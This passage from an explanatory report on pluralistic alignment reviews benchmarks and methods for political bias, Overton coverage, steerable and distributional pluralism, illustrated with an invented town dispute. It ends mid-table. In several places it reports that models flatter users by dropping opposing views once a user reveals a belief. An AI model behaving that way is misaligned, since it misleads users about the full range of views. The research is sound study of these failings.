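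This may help explain why the results differ so much from PARETO's. Grok 4 came near the top of Anthropic's test, but Grok 4.1's default answers were the least popular overall in PARETO. Llama was far behind in Anthropic's test but close to the other models in PARETO. The comparison is rough, since most model versions differ and Anthropic ran some models with their usual background instructions.

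Anthropic also measured how often each model acknowledged opposing views, which has more to do with balance within an answer. Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%, so every model tested left out opposing views more than half the time. That isn't necessarily a fault when a user has asked for a persuasive essay.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) covers about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader, a version of GPT-5, looks for five faults:

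- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The worst scores for older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones, and strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect. PARETO's human raters also rated answers to charged questions lower, so these questions were harder to handle by both measures.

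OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so you can't tell much from this figure about how the model handles a political question.

In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual verdicts about even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. But two models can agree with each other and still be wrong about what people would think. Verdicts also depend on the grader. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but hadn't done what the user asked. The graders' results differed most for Llama 4.

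Models can look worse when people judge their answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in research published by the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University, collected 180,126 human judgments of models' responses to 30 political prompts. People, even Democrats, saw nearly all of the leading models as left-leaning. Telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. But an answer with no slant, such as a refusal, can still please nobody, as Stray and colleagues point out.

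Stray and colleagues also criticize developers' tests as proprietary and opaque. The criticism is unfair to Anthropic, which published its dataset and its instructions to the graders, so anyone could show the same answers to people on both sides.

### Approving of rules instead of answers

People could also vote on the rules a model should follow instead of on individual answers. One vote could then cover thousands of questions. The usual way to train on written rules is constitutional AI, in which a language model judges answers against a list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic drew many of the principles in its constitution from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

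In October 2023, Anthropic announced an early attempt to involve the public. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, collected statements from members of the public, turned them into a constitution and trained a model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the resulting model as equal or even superior in performance, and as a step towards more democratic alignment. However, the chosen principles applied to everyone who used the model, including people who disagreed with some or all of them.

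Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) raise another difficulty in *Chain of Alignment*. A vague constitutional principle, such as an instruction to choose the response with the "most good qualities", leaves the model rather than the public to decide what counts as good. With more precise rules, the people voting must guess what effects the rules will have, so two people who want the same outcome for someone in a mental-health crisis may disagree about which reply would bring it about.

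Their solution is to let the public choose objectives and experts write the rules. They tried it on three kinds of mental-health question, from requests for information to emergencies. For each kind, about 300 Americans proposed outcomes a chatbot should bring about or avoid, and values it should respect. The team scored each statement by its lowest approval in any segment of the population, with segments based on age, party, religion, income and several other traits. Only about ten people voted on each statement, so a program predicted most of the votes.

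GPT-4 turned the statements with broad support into draft objectives, and seven mental-health experts revised them. About 300 more people then voted on these. An objective passed if it had more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every segment. Konya and colleagues admit that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary.

Depending on the kind of question, 96% to 98% of participants supported the final set of objectives as a whole, with a margin of error of two percentage points. In the least supportive segment, support was 92% to 96%, with a margin of three points. These margins cover only sampling error, and the sample differed from the public in some ways. For example, only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of Americans in a Pew survey.

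The experts then wrote between nine and 27 rules for each kind of question. One objective for emergencies is that the user avoids impulsive actions, and a matching rule tells the model not to give unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as breaking up with a partner. To weight each rule, the team took the share of experts who thought it would help achieve an objective, subtracted the share who thought it would hurt, and averaged the result over all the objectives. GPT-4o judges how well an answer follows each rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it, and the answer's score is

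sum of (rule's weight × how well the answer follows it) / sum of the weights

If an answer follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5. Across 65 answers, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' assessments. This suggests that the rules capture the experts' judgment, but 65 answers is a small test, and nobody asked the public to rate the answers.

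An earlier process in which the public voted on a policy for mental-health questions had reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that support rose because people agree more easily on objectives than on policies. That is probably right, since few people would oppose helping someone in distress to avoid impulsive actions. But the harder decisions still come later, when experts choose the rules and when two objectives conflict. Konya and colleagues looked for objectives that people share and left conflicting ones to future work.

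Almost everyone in the town might agree that people should be able to cycle safely and that residents who can't walk far should be able to park at their doors. The model would still have to decide what to say about a street with no room for both.

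## How does covering every reasonable view differ from winning approval?

An answer can win approval from both sides of a dispute without stating either side's case, as Compromise does in the town. Overton pluralism requires an answer to include every reasonable view, even those that many readers reject.

### Which views are reasonable?

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. For a question x, the Overton window is the set of all reasonable answers:

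W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response to x contains everything in W(x), either as a list or combined into one text.

The difficulty is in defining "reasonable". A view can qualify through either evidence or popularity, so a popular belief with little evidence counts as reasonable. The definition also doesn't specify what percentage of the population counts as "significant swaths". If the town required 15% support, the disabled residents' view would have to qualify on evidence, because they are only 10% of the population. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety.

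Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping similar answers, and then filtering out unreasonable views. The filter could be a second survey, a minimum level of support, or a rule that the developer sets. The majority decides which minority views are reasonable if the filter is a survey; otherwise, whoever picks the threshold or writes the rule decides.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

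Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned the definition into a test called OvertonBench. For each question, they compute

coverage = viewpoints that the answer covers / all viewpoints in the window

and a model's score is its average coverage over all questions.

The team recruited 1,208 people to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 45 came from PRISM and covered subjects such as family, work and religion. The other 15 were about politics and came from research by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Participants first wrote a short statement of their own view, then read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). Finally, they voted on at least ten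 statements by other participants.

A clustering algorithm adapted from Polis uses these votes to group people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group rates it at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The formal definition is slightly different, requiring a majority of the group to feel represented. If six of ten people rated an answer 5 and the other four rated it 1, the average would be 3.4, so the answer would not cover their viewpoint even though most of them felt fully represented.

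The votes on gun control produced six groups. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, one with 61% of participants, who wanted stricter laws, and one with 5%, who held a mixed position. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33. On the weighted version of this metric, which counts each group in proportion to its size, o4-mini scored 0.66. None of the other seven models covered any group on this question.

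The table shows the models' scores, adjusted for differences between questions.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted by group size | Political questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
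| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

All the models score far below 1, but most of the differences between them in the first column are small enough to be due to chance. Only Gemma 3 was significantly below average. The rankings also depend on the subject. DeepSeek V3 did worst on political questions and best on the others. Even if we count a viewpoint as covered when any of the eight models covered it, the score is only 0.69.

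Some of the shortfall comes from the way the test counts viewpoints. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm sorted 61 participants into 13 groups. DeepSeek V3 covered two of them, which together held 82% of the participants, so it scored 0.15. The published figures imply that each of the other 11 groups was a single person. One person in 61 is not a significant share of the population, and nobody checked whether those 11 views were reasonable on other grounds.

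The weighted scores largely avoid this problem, but they are also low. An answer that covered only the largest group on every question would score 0.52, and every model except DeepSeek V3 scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who hold the same view may disagree about whether an answer represents it. They also report that participants approved of 85% of the statements written within their own group and 49% of those written outside it. This is evidence that the groups differ, but it is weaker because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes.

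Surveying people about every new model is expensive, so the team tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict their ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when each person's average rating of the other answers was used as the prediction. The team reports a correlation of 0.88 between the resulting model ranking and the human one, but they replaced only one model's ratings at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation is only about 0.26, mainly because Gemini put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh. The same prediction method gave Grok 4 a score of 0.35 on the political questions, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, but these scores are weak evidence of how people would rate the newer models.

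In 2024, Lake, Choi and Durrett gave some reason to expect better. They argued that preference training moves models from distributional pluralism towards Overton pluralism, so that a single answer includes views that used to be spread over several. They measured Overton pluralism by the share of answers that included both perspectives on simple yes-or-no questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that two-sided questions are unrealistic. On their own questions, the votes produced an average of seven to ten groups, so a model that reliably mentions two sides can still miss most of them.

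### Taking the list of views from a crowd

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, built a test called PluralEval that doesn't need a new survey because it uses about 1,200 existing discussions from Reddit forums on economics, politics and personal conduct. They split every comment into single opinions, grouped similar opinions and summarized each group as one viewpoint. A language model then judges which of these viewpoints the tested model's answer expresses.

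Suppose a resident of the town comments that cycle lanes would make the school run safer but would hurt the bakery. PluralEval would split this comment into two opinions and might put them into different clusters, so an answer could cover both without representing anyone who holds them together. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) suggests that this matters. It compares book reviews by people and by models, counting both single points and combinations of points, which it treats as perspectives. When prompted with different personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the clusters of single points across a set of reviews, but coverage of perspectives was considerably lower for every model.

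An answer can also express a view without making the people who hold it feel represented. If a model mentioned the disabled residents in half a sentence, PluralEval could count their view as covered even though the residents would give the answer a 2. A peer reviewer asked for evidence that higher PluralEval scores match what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that a person could judge this only by knowing all of the crowd's views. OvertonBench avoids that problem by asking each person only about their own view.

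PluralEval's judge agreed with human raters on 80% of 100 test cases. In most of its errors, it accepted as a match an opinion that was on the same topic as the one in the discussion but subtly different, so PluralEval probably overstates coverage somewhat. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit and the debate site Kialo, finds that models also overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread arguments that concede a point to the other side.

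The list of views also depends on who posts. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to treat their results as specific to the platform. If no disabled residents posted in the town's forum, their view would be missing from the list, and an answer that ignored it could get a perfect score.

In PluralEval, coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, because models left out opposing views. Models' judgments of popularity also changed. GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions from discussions about personal conduct fell from 77% to 71% after the user stated a belief. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that the main failure of today's assistants is this tendency to agree with the user, not insufficient coverage. PluralEval's results suggest that the tendency causes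 some of the gaps in coverage, which developers will miss if they measure coverage only on neutral questions.

### Training a model to cover more views

A developer can also use coverage as a training reward. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) started with ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 social situations with machine-written, human-reviewed perspectives. They removed near-duplicates and added perspectives where necessary, so that each situation had at least five. The trained model should cover these reference perspectives.

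The model learns to write a list of perspectives, followed by a summary for the user. A second program measures how similar each listed perspective is to each reference. It accepts a pair only if each is the other's closest match and their similarity exceeds a threshold, then removes both, so one vague sentence can't count as several views. The reward is

reward = α × (references matched / all references) + β × (distinct perspectives / perspectives listed) + format bonus

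where α and β are weights that the developer sets, and the format bonus is at most 0.2. Suppose the town's references are the views of its three groups, and a model lists four perspectives. If three match the references and the fourth repeats one of them, the first fraction is 3/3 and the second is 3/4.

Fu and colleagues tested the trained models with a separate program that checks whether one text follows from another. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, averaged 46.7 after training. The untrained version averaged 27.2 when explicitly prompted for several perspectives and 16.6 otherwise. The trained model scored 37% higher than GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with nearly seven times as many parameters. Scores fell from 54.6 with five references to 45.1 with more than ten.

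This is a large gain at covering a list of views, and prompting alone did not achieve it. But the list was mostly machine-generated, and no one was asked during training whether an answer represented them. The coverage reward also depends on the listed perspectives rather than the summary the user reads. It doesn't penalize distinct perspectives that match no reference, so a model could gain by adding doubtful views, since one might match. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want evidence that people actually support the views a model presents, because many different answers can still miss the positions people hold.

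They also found only four works that met their criteria for studying Overton pluralism, and all four covered a population as a whole. None tested whether an answer covers the range of views within a country or subgroup. The ten disabled residents may well disagree with each other about the street, and a test that treats them as one viewpoint would not detect that disagreement.

### When adding a view costs approval

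Stray and colleagues object that OvertonBench's score always improves when an answer includes more perspectives. Their own target accounts for the possibility that including one group's view may lower another group's approval, and for the fact that longer answers are harder to read.

The objection applies to the definition, because adding a reasonable view never removes another from the list. It applies less well to OvertonBench as Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran it. An opponent of the cycle lanes might rate an answer 4 for representing her view, but only 3 if the answer added two more paragraphs making the case for the lanes. If enough opponents did the same, their group would no longer count as covered. The objection applies more strongly to the reward that Fu and colleagues use, since no reader's reaction can lower it.

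One OvertonBench question, on firing government workers, produced 19 groups, so a 150-word answer covering them all equally would have about eight words for each.

One argument for coverage is that it protects views that other people dislike. If a developer trains for cross-group approval, a paragraph that annoys one camp counts against the answer, even if it is the only place where another group's case appears. Under a coverage target, the annoyance matters only if those readers stop feeling that the answer represents them. Poole-Dayan and colleagues similarly argue that a bland centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views. Across seven models, those with higher coverage tended to have a stronger perceived political slant, with a correlation of −0.41. With so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance, so it illustrates the argument but is weak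 evidence for it.

We can compare the two targets using the town's approval rates if we count a group as covered when at least half of its members approve of the answer. Approval is only a stand-in for coverage, because people can approve of an answer that doesn't state their view.

| Answer | Groups covered | Coverage | Coverage weighted by group size | Lowest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
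| All Views | All three | 3/3 | 100% | 65% |
| Compromise | Supporters, opponents | 2/3 | 90% | 20% |
| Against | Opponents, disabled residents | 2/3 | 45% | 10% |
| For | Supporters | 1/3 | 55% | 10% |
| Access | Disabled residents | 1/3 | 10% | 30% |

With three groups, All Views has both the highest minimum approval and the highest coverage. The same answer will often do best on both targets, because an answer that sets out each group's case gives each group something to approve of. In PARETO, too, balanced answers reached maximum equal approval most often.

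Coverage and cross-group approval differ when an answer does well with every group the developer counts. If the town counts only supporters and opponents, Compromise and All Views tie with full coverage, but Compromise still scores higher on cross-group approval. The targets also differ on answers that some group strongly rejects. Compromise and Against tie on coverage because each covers two groups, although only 10% of supporters approve of Against. Access covers only one group, but its lowest approval rate is higher than Compromise's.

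The result also depends on the threshold. If a group counted as covered only when at least 70% of it approved, All Views would cover only the disabled residents, while Compromise would still cover two groups. This modest change would make Compromise the winner. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried thresholds between 3.6 and 4 on their five-point scale. The top three models stayed the same, but the ranking of all eight changed somewhat.

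### Disagreements that coverage can and can't handle

Covering every reasonable view works best for conflicts of values, where a reader may want to understand the positions before choosing one. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for advice, because models often give confident and inconsistent opinions that affect what users decide. Someone who asks whether to leave a secure job for a more meaningful one probably gains more from seeing the reasons on each side than from an answer that most people find acceptable.

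Covering every reasonable view also suits some ambiguous requests. If "the plan" could mean one street or the whole town, the model can answer for both, although asking which one the user means is usually quicker. Differences of taste are harder to cover. An answer can describe two policies, but it can't be both 50 and 350 words long, so a developer can't settle a disagreement about length by covering both preferences. Rating errors can also do harm. A participant who votes carelessly may end up as a group of one, and answers will then lose marks for failing to represent a view that nobody holds.

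False balance is most likely when facts are disputed. Suppose the town runs a trial and shop sales hold steady, but a third of residents still believe that sales collapsed. The belief is popular enough to enter the window, but an answer that gives it equal space would mislead people about the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has, but note that models struggle to do this. Leaving out a real dispute is also a mistake. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 factual claims that are disputed in Wikidata, an open database, and none reliably acknowledged the dispute.

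When interests conflict, covering every reasonable view can show who would lose what, but someone still has to choose. All Views lists the supporters' wish for a safe route, the opponents' wish to keep the parking and ten residents' need for spaces at their doors, but it doesn't recommend what to build. That may be appropriate while the council is deliberating, since the decision belongs to the council and not to the model. It doesn't help a clerk who has asked the model to draft the final traffic order, because the order must either keep the parking or remove it. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one result can be useful when a system has to choose an action, but even a complete list of reasonable views contains no rule for combining them.

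## When should different people or samples get different answers?

With majority-preference training, cross-group approval or Overton pluralism, the goal is one answer for everyone. Steerable pluralism lets the answer vary with the requested perspective, and distributional pluralism lets it vary from one sample to the next.

In the town, a steerable model could give the For answer to supporters of the cycle lanes, the Against answer to opponents and the Access answer to disabled residents. Each group would then get its favorite answer, and approval would be 95% in each. No single answer gets close to 95% approval in all three groups.

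The real gain is probably smaller than in the invented numbers, because people in the PARETO study on average scored arguments for their own side only slightly higher than balanced answers.

### What a steered answer has to do

Sorensen and colleagues define a steerable model relative to a set of attributes A, which may be cultures, schools of thought, particular values or combinations of these. Given a question x and an attribute a from A, the model must give an answer that is consistent with a or follows from it. They want steerability partly because a model trained heavily towards one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. They cite evidence that many language models lean towards male, White, American, liberal and wealthy perspectives.

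A user can ask for a perspective they don't hold. A supporter of the lanes who is preparing for a public meeting may want the opponents' case, and a steerable model should supply it. Steering therefore differs from personalization, which tries to predict what a particular person would like.

Someone still has to decide which attributes the model will accept. Sorensen and colleagues would exclude some, such as hate speech, but acknowledge that this choice is as subjective as deciding which views are reasonable enough to include in an Overton answer.

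### Matching answers to a profile

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, steer towards a profile of several attributes at once. The profile gives each attribute a target between 0 and 1, for example 1 for care and 0.5 for liberty. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, chooses among ready-made responses in three steps:

1. For each attribute, a program gives a language model the definition, the question, all the candidate responses and five similar examples that already have scores.
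2. The language model writes a short piece of reasoning and then scores every response on that attribute.
3. The program rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and picks the response closest to the profile.

The distance in the last step is

distance = √((s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …)

where s₁ is the response's score on the first attribute and t₁ is the target for it. Suppose one response scores 0.8 for care and 0.3 for liberty, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. Their distances from the profile above are 0.28 and 0.57, so the program picks the first response.

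The language model therefore judges the responses but doesn't choose among them. This helps because models favor responses with high scores on most attributes. When Adams and colleagues described the profile in the prompt and told the model to choose, it did poorly on profiles that called for low scores.

They tested both approaches on two datasets. The first contains moral questions from Reddit with chatbots' replies. Three crowdworkers had labeled each reply for care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The second is HelpSteer2, which has labels for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A choice was correct if the chosen response's human labels were the closest to the profile. With two responses, random guessing would be right half the time.

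| Dataset | Llama model | Profile described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2 | 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Comparative regression did better in every row, but it was still wrong on about four in ten moral questions. Using the much larger model hardly helped on those questions, possibly because labels from three crowdworkers are too rough a standard to show further improvement. Giving the prompted model worked examples didn't help, so comparative regression's advantage seems to come from separating the scoring from the choice.

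The method is slower than prompting because it needs a separate prompt for each attribute, but the program can store the scores and reuse them for any new profile. The method can't write a better answer than the candidates it is given. If every candidate is a version of Compromise, a resident who needs to park at her door gets the least bad version. This is likely to happen because models tend to produce similar answers, as Zhang and colleagues documented.

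### Consulting a pool of community models

In *Modular Pluralism*, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a system that writes new answers. They trained six copies of a small language model, Mistral-7B, on different material: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and social media with the same three leanings. When a user asks a question, each copy, called a "community model", writes a comment. A larger model such as ChatGPT then picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on it.

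The developer needs no access to the larger model's internal workings, so the method also works with commercial models. The same pool can serve the other pluralistic targets. For an Overton answer, the larger model summarizes all the comments. For a distributional one, it estimates how likely each possible answer is given each comment, and the system averages these estimates, weighting each community by its share of the population.

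In one test of steering, the model read a situation and a value, then had to judge whether the value supported the action, opposed it or could go either way. ChatGPT was right 60% of the time by itself, 66% when prompted for diverse perspectives and 73% with the community models. Another test used OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions. The model had to pick the most common answer in a named group, such as Republicans or people with a certain level of education. ChatGPT scored 53.1% by itself and 56.4% with the community models. Prompting for diverse perspectives lowered its score to 48.9%.

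The OpinionQA test has a serious weakness as a measure of faithfulness. If 55% of a group choose one option and 45% choose another, a model that attributes the first option to every member gets a perfect score. A model can therefore do well by predicting the group's majority view, and a stereotype may be enough for that.

A steerable system also depends on which communities are in the pool. Suppose the town had community models for supporters and opponents but none for disabled residents. The larger model might choose the opponents' comment as the nearest match for disabled residents and write Against, which 60% of them approve of, instead of Access, which 95% approve of. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that no weighting of the components can recover a perspective that none of them represents.

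Feng and colleagues address this by adding another model to the pool. After they added one trained on texts about Asian cultures, the system's answers moved 5.2% closer to survey results from Japan and India. A model for African cultures brought them 6.7% closer to results from Nigeria and Kenya. However, a single model for a continent is very coarse, and a group as small as the town's disabled residents may not have written enough to train one.

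Later systems change what the components represent. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which includes Modular Pluralism among its baselines, uses roles instead of political communities. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a role may express the responsibilities of a job rather than the preferences of the person doing it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) lists VISPA, EthosAgents, Cultural Palette and PluralLLM as further attempts to make models reflect plural values.

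### Has the model moved towards the group or past it?

A model that changes its answer when told to speak for a group has shown only that it responds to the instruction. To test whether it represents the group, Wu and Bodhwani compare its answers with the group's own survey answers, before and after steering:

gain from steering = distance from the group before − distance from the group after

One way to measure the distance is total variation. For two sets of shares P and Q, it is

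TV(P, Q) = ½ × the sum over all answers of |P(answer) − Q(answer)|

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no answers in common. Suppose that 60% of a group supports a policy and an unsteered model supports it half the time, so the model's distance from the group is 0.10. When told to answer as a member of the group, the model supports the policy 95% of the time, and the distance rises to 0.35. The gain is 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25. Steering moved the model in the right direction, but so far that its default answers were closer to the group's views.

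Wu and Bodhwani also recommend checking that rewording the instruction doesn't change the result much and that steering doesn't damage unrelated abilities. They suggest including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that invents differences there is amplifying a stereotype. They describe a recent measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation, which tests whether a model flattens real differences between countries or exaggerates them into caricature.

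Even a model that passes by matching how many opponents want to keep the parking might give the wrong reasons for their view. A user who asks for the opponents' case mostly wants to know those reasons.

### Stereotypes, flattery and separate facts

Broader labels misdescribe more people. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering towards broad attributes can flatten the views of the people they stand for. The surveys of raters lend this warning some support. Among the Americans and Germans who rated answers about gender, agreement about toxicity was low both among men and among women. In the Malaysian survey, 73% of Malay respondents supported privileges for the Bumiputera, so an answer written for "Malays" in general would misrepresent up to 27% of them. More specific labels help, but each covers fewer people, so the developer has less evidence about what they think.

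A model risks flattering users when it infers from them which perspective to present. A resident who asks for the case against the lanes knows that she is getting one side. If she only mentions that she drives to work, and the model leaves out the case for the lanes without telling her, she may think she has the full account. Models did something similar in the PluralEval tests, leaving out more opposing views once the user had revealed a belief, although nobody had asked them to take a side.

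With enough steering, a model could also give groups conflicting factual claims. Suppose the trial shows that shop sales held steady, but opponents believe that sales collapsed. A model steered to the opponents' perspective could repeat the false claim, and they would probably approve. Their approval wouldn't reveal the error, because they already believe the claim. A developer could let users steer the values in an answer but not the facts, so that an opponent gets the strongest case for parking along with the real sales figures. Values and facts can't always be separated clearly, since choosing which true facts to mention is also a way of steering.

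In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) worry that a model tailored to each individual would reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarization. They offer this as a reason to train a few models instead of one per person, but they don't measure the effect. The PluralEval tests don't measure it either, since they covered what models left out, not how users' beliefs changed.

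### Giving each answer its share

A distributional model has a population to imitate and no individual user to suit. For a question x and a population g, it should satisfy

P_M(answer | x, g) ≈ P_H(answer | x, g)

where P_M is how often the model gives an answer and P_H is how often people in the population do. In the town, For is the favorite of 55 people, Against of 35 and Access of 10. A model that matched these first choices would write For 55% of the time, Against 35% and Access 10%.

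A supporter would then have a 55% chance of seeing For, which 95% of supporters approve of, and smaller chances of seeing the other two. Expected approval among supporters is 0.55 × 95% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.10 × 30%, or about 59%. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| What the model does | Supporters | Opponents | Disabled residents | All 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers each group to its favorite | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
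| Always writes Compromise | 75% | 75% | 20% | 69.5% |
| Always writes All Views | 65% | 65% | 70% | 65.5% |
| Samples For, Against and Access 55:35:10 | 59% | 43% | 36% | 51% |

Every group would do better if the model always wrote All Views. Sampling represents the town accurately, but each resident sees only one draw, which is often another group's favorite. If all ten disabled residents asked once, only one would get Access on average, and there is about a 35% chance that none would.

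Distributional pluralism is still useful to a planner who wants to know how residents might respond to a consultation. She needs the 55:35:10 split, which she could not learn from All Views because it is nobody's first choice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations, piloting surveys and similar work, and advise against random variation when a model's behavior needs tight control. They also note that it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that a general assistant such as ChatGPT has no obvious population to match.

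### What a good match can hide

Total variation counts every misplaced percentage point equally. Suppose one model writes For 60% of the time, Against 40% and Access never, while another writes For 45%, Against 45% and Access 10%. Both are 0.10 away from the town's first choices, but the first model never writes Access, the disabled residents' favorite answer.

Jensen–Shannon divergence, another common measure, reacts more strongly to the missing answer. It compares each set of shares with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

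JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) is the sum over all answers of P × log(P/M). With natural logarithms, the model that never writes Access scores 0.036 and the other scores 0.006. Still, 0.036 looks small on a scale that runs to 0.69. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to report which answers a model has stopped giving, along with the overall distance.

A model can match the overall distribution of answers perfectly and still be wrong about each group. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate this with two equal-sized groups that split in opposite ways on a yes-or-no question, and a hypothetical model that gives each group the other's split.

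| | People who say yes | Model's answers that say yes |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% |
| Second group | 20% | 80% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% |

The overall distance is zero, but within each group it is 0.6. The model has swapped the groups' answers, so the errors cancel in the total. This doesn't matter to a planner who only wants the total, but one who uses the model to learn what each group thinks before deciding whom to consult will attribute each group's views to the other.

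Wu and Bodhwani don't claim to have found a model that does this, but most tests couldn't detect it. Their survey records 18 cases in which a study tested distributional matching against a population. Ten used countries or regions, three used a whole population, and only five used subgroups.

Testing smaller subgroups gives less certain results. A survey of 1,000 people may include only a handful who are, say, young, rural and religious. The difference between the model's answers and the survey's can then be smaller than the margin of error for that group, and a model that appears to misrepresent those people may be closer to the group's true views than the sample is.

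### How closely do models match surveys?

Feng and colleagues compared models with GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey results from many countries. They measured the gap with Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. The table gives averages across countries.

| Method | Llama 2 13B | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 0.329 | 0.360 |
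| After alignment training | 0.322 | 0.435 |
| After alignment training, asked for diverse perspectives | 0.337 | 0.390 |
| After alignment training, with community models | 0.286 | 0.316 |
| Before alignment training, with community models | 0.274 | 0.274 |

Alignment training moved ChatGPT further from public opinion but made almost no difference to Llama. The community models helped both, and the closest matches came from pairing them with a larger model without alignment training. Among the seven countries the team examined closely, the improvement was largest for the United States and smallest for Nigeria, as one might expect given that the community models were trained mainly on American media.

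Results on moral dilemmas were more mixed. Aligned models were suitably certain about easy cases but too certain about hard ones, while unaligned models had the opposite problem. The community models brought both closer to the target overall. For hard cases, though, the researchers assumed the target was an even split instead of surveying people.

These are older models, and newer methods train models directly on the distribution of survey answers. Wu and Bodhwani advise testing models trained this way on questions and groups that were not in the training data. Different benchmarks often draw on the same surveys, so a model can score well partly because it was trained on the surveys used to test it.

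A model's accuracy about public opinion also depends on how a researcher asks. The model can state that 55% of the town supports the lanes, or it can answer the question 100 times and favor the lanes in 55 replies. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) summarizes a finding by Meister and colleagues (2025) that models are generally more accurate when they state the shares than when they reproduce them through samples. A model may therefore state the shares accurately and still fail at distributional pluralism, which requires its answers to divide in the same way as opinion does.

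### Reaching the edges of what people write

Survey questions come with a fixed list of options, but most requests to a language model don't. Yang and colleagues tested open-ended writing. People and models thought up uses for everyday objects, listed words with unrelated meanings and wrote Harry Potter fan fiction. The team converted every text into a point in space, with similar texts close together, and counted a human text as "reached" if a model's text landed within a set radius of it. For comparison, they replaced the model's texts with a second, equally large set of human texts and counted again.

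The model figures are averages over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less likely words.

| Task | Reached by other people | Reached by models, temperature 1.0 | Reached by models, temperature 0.3 |
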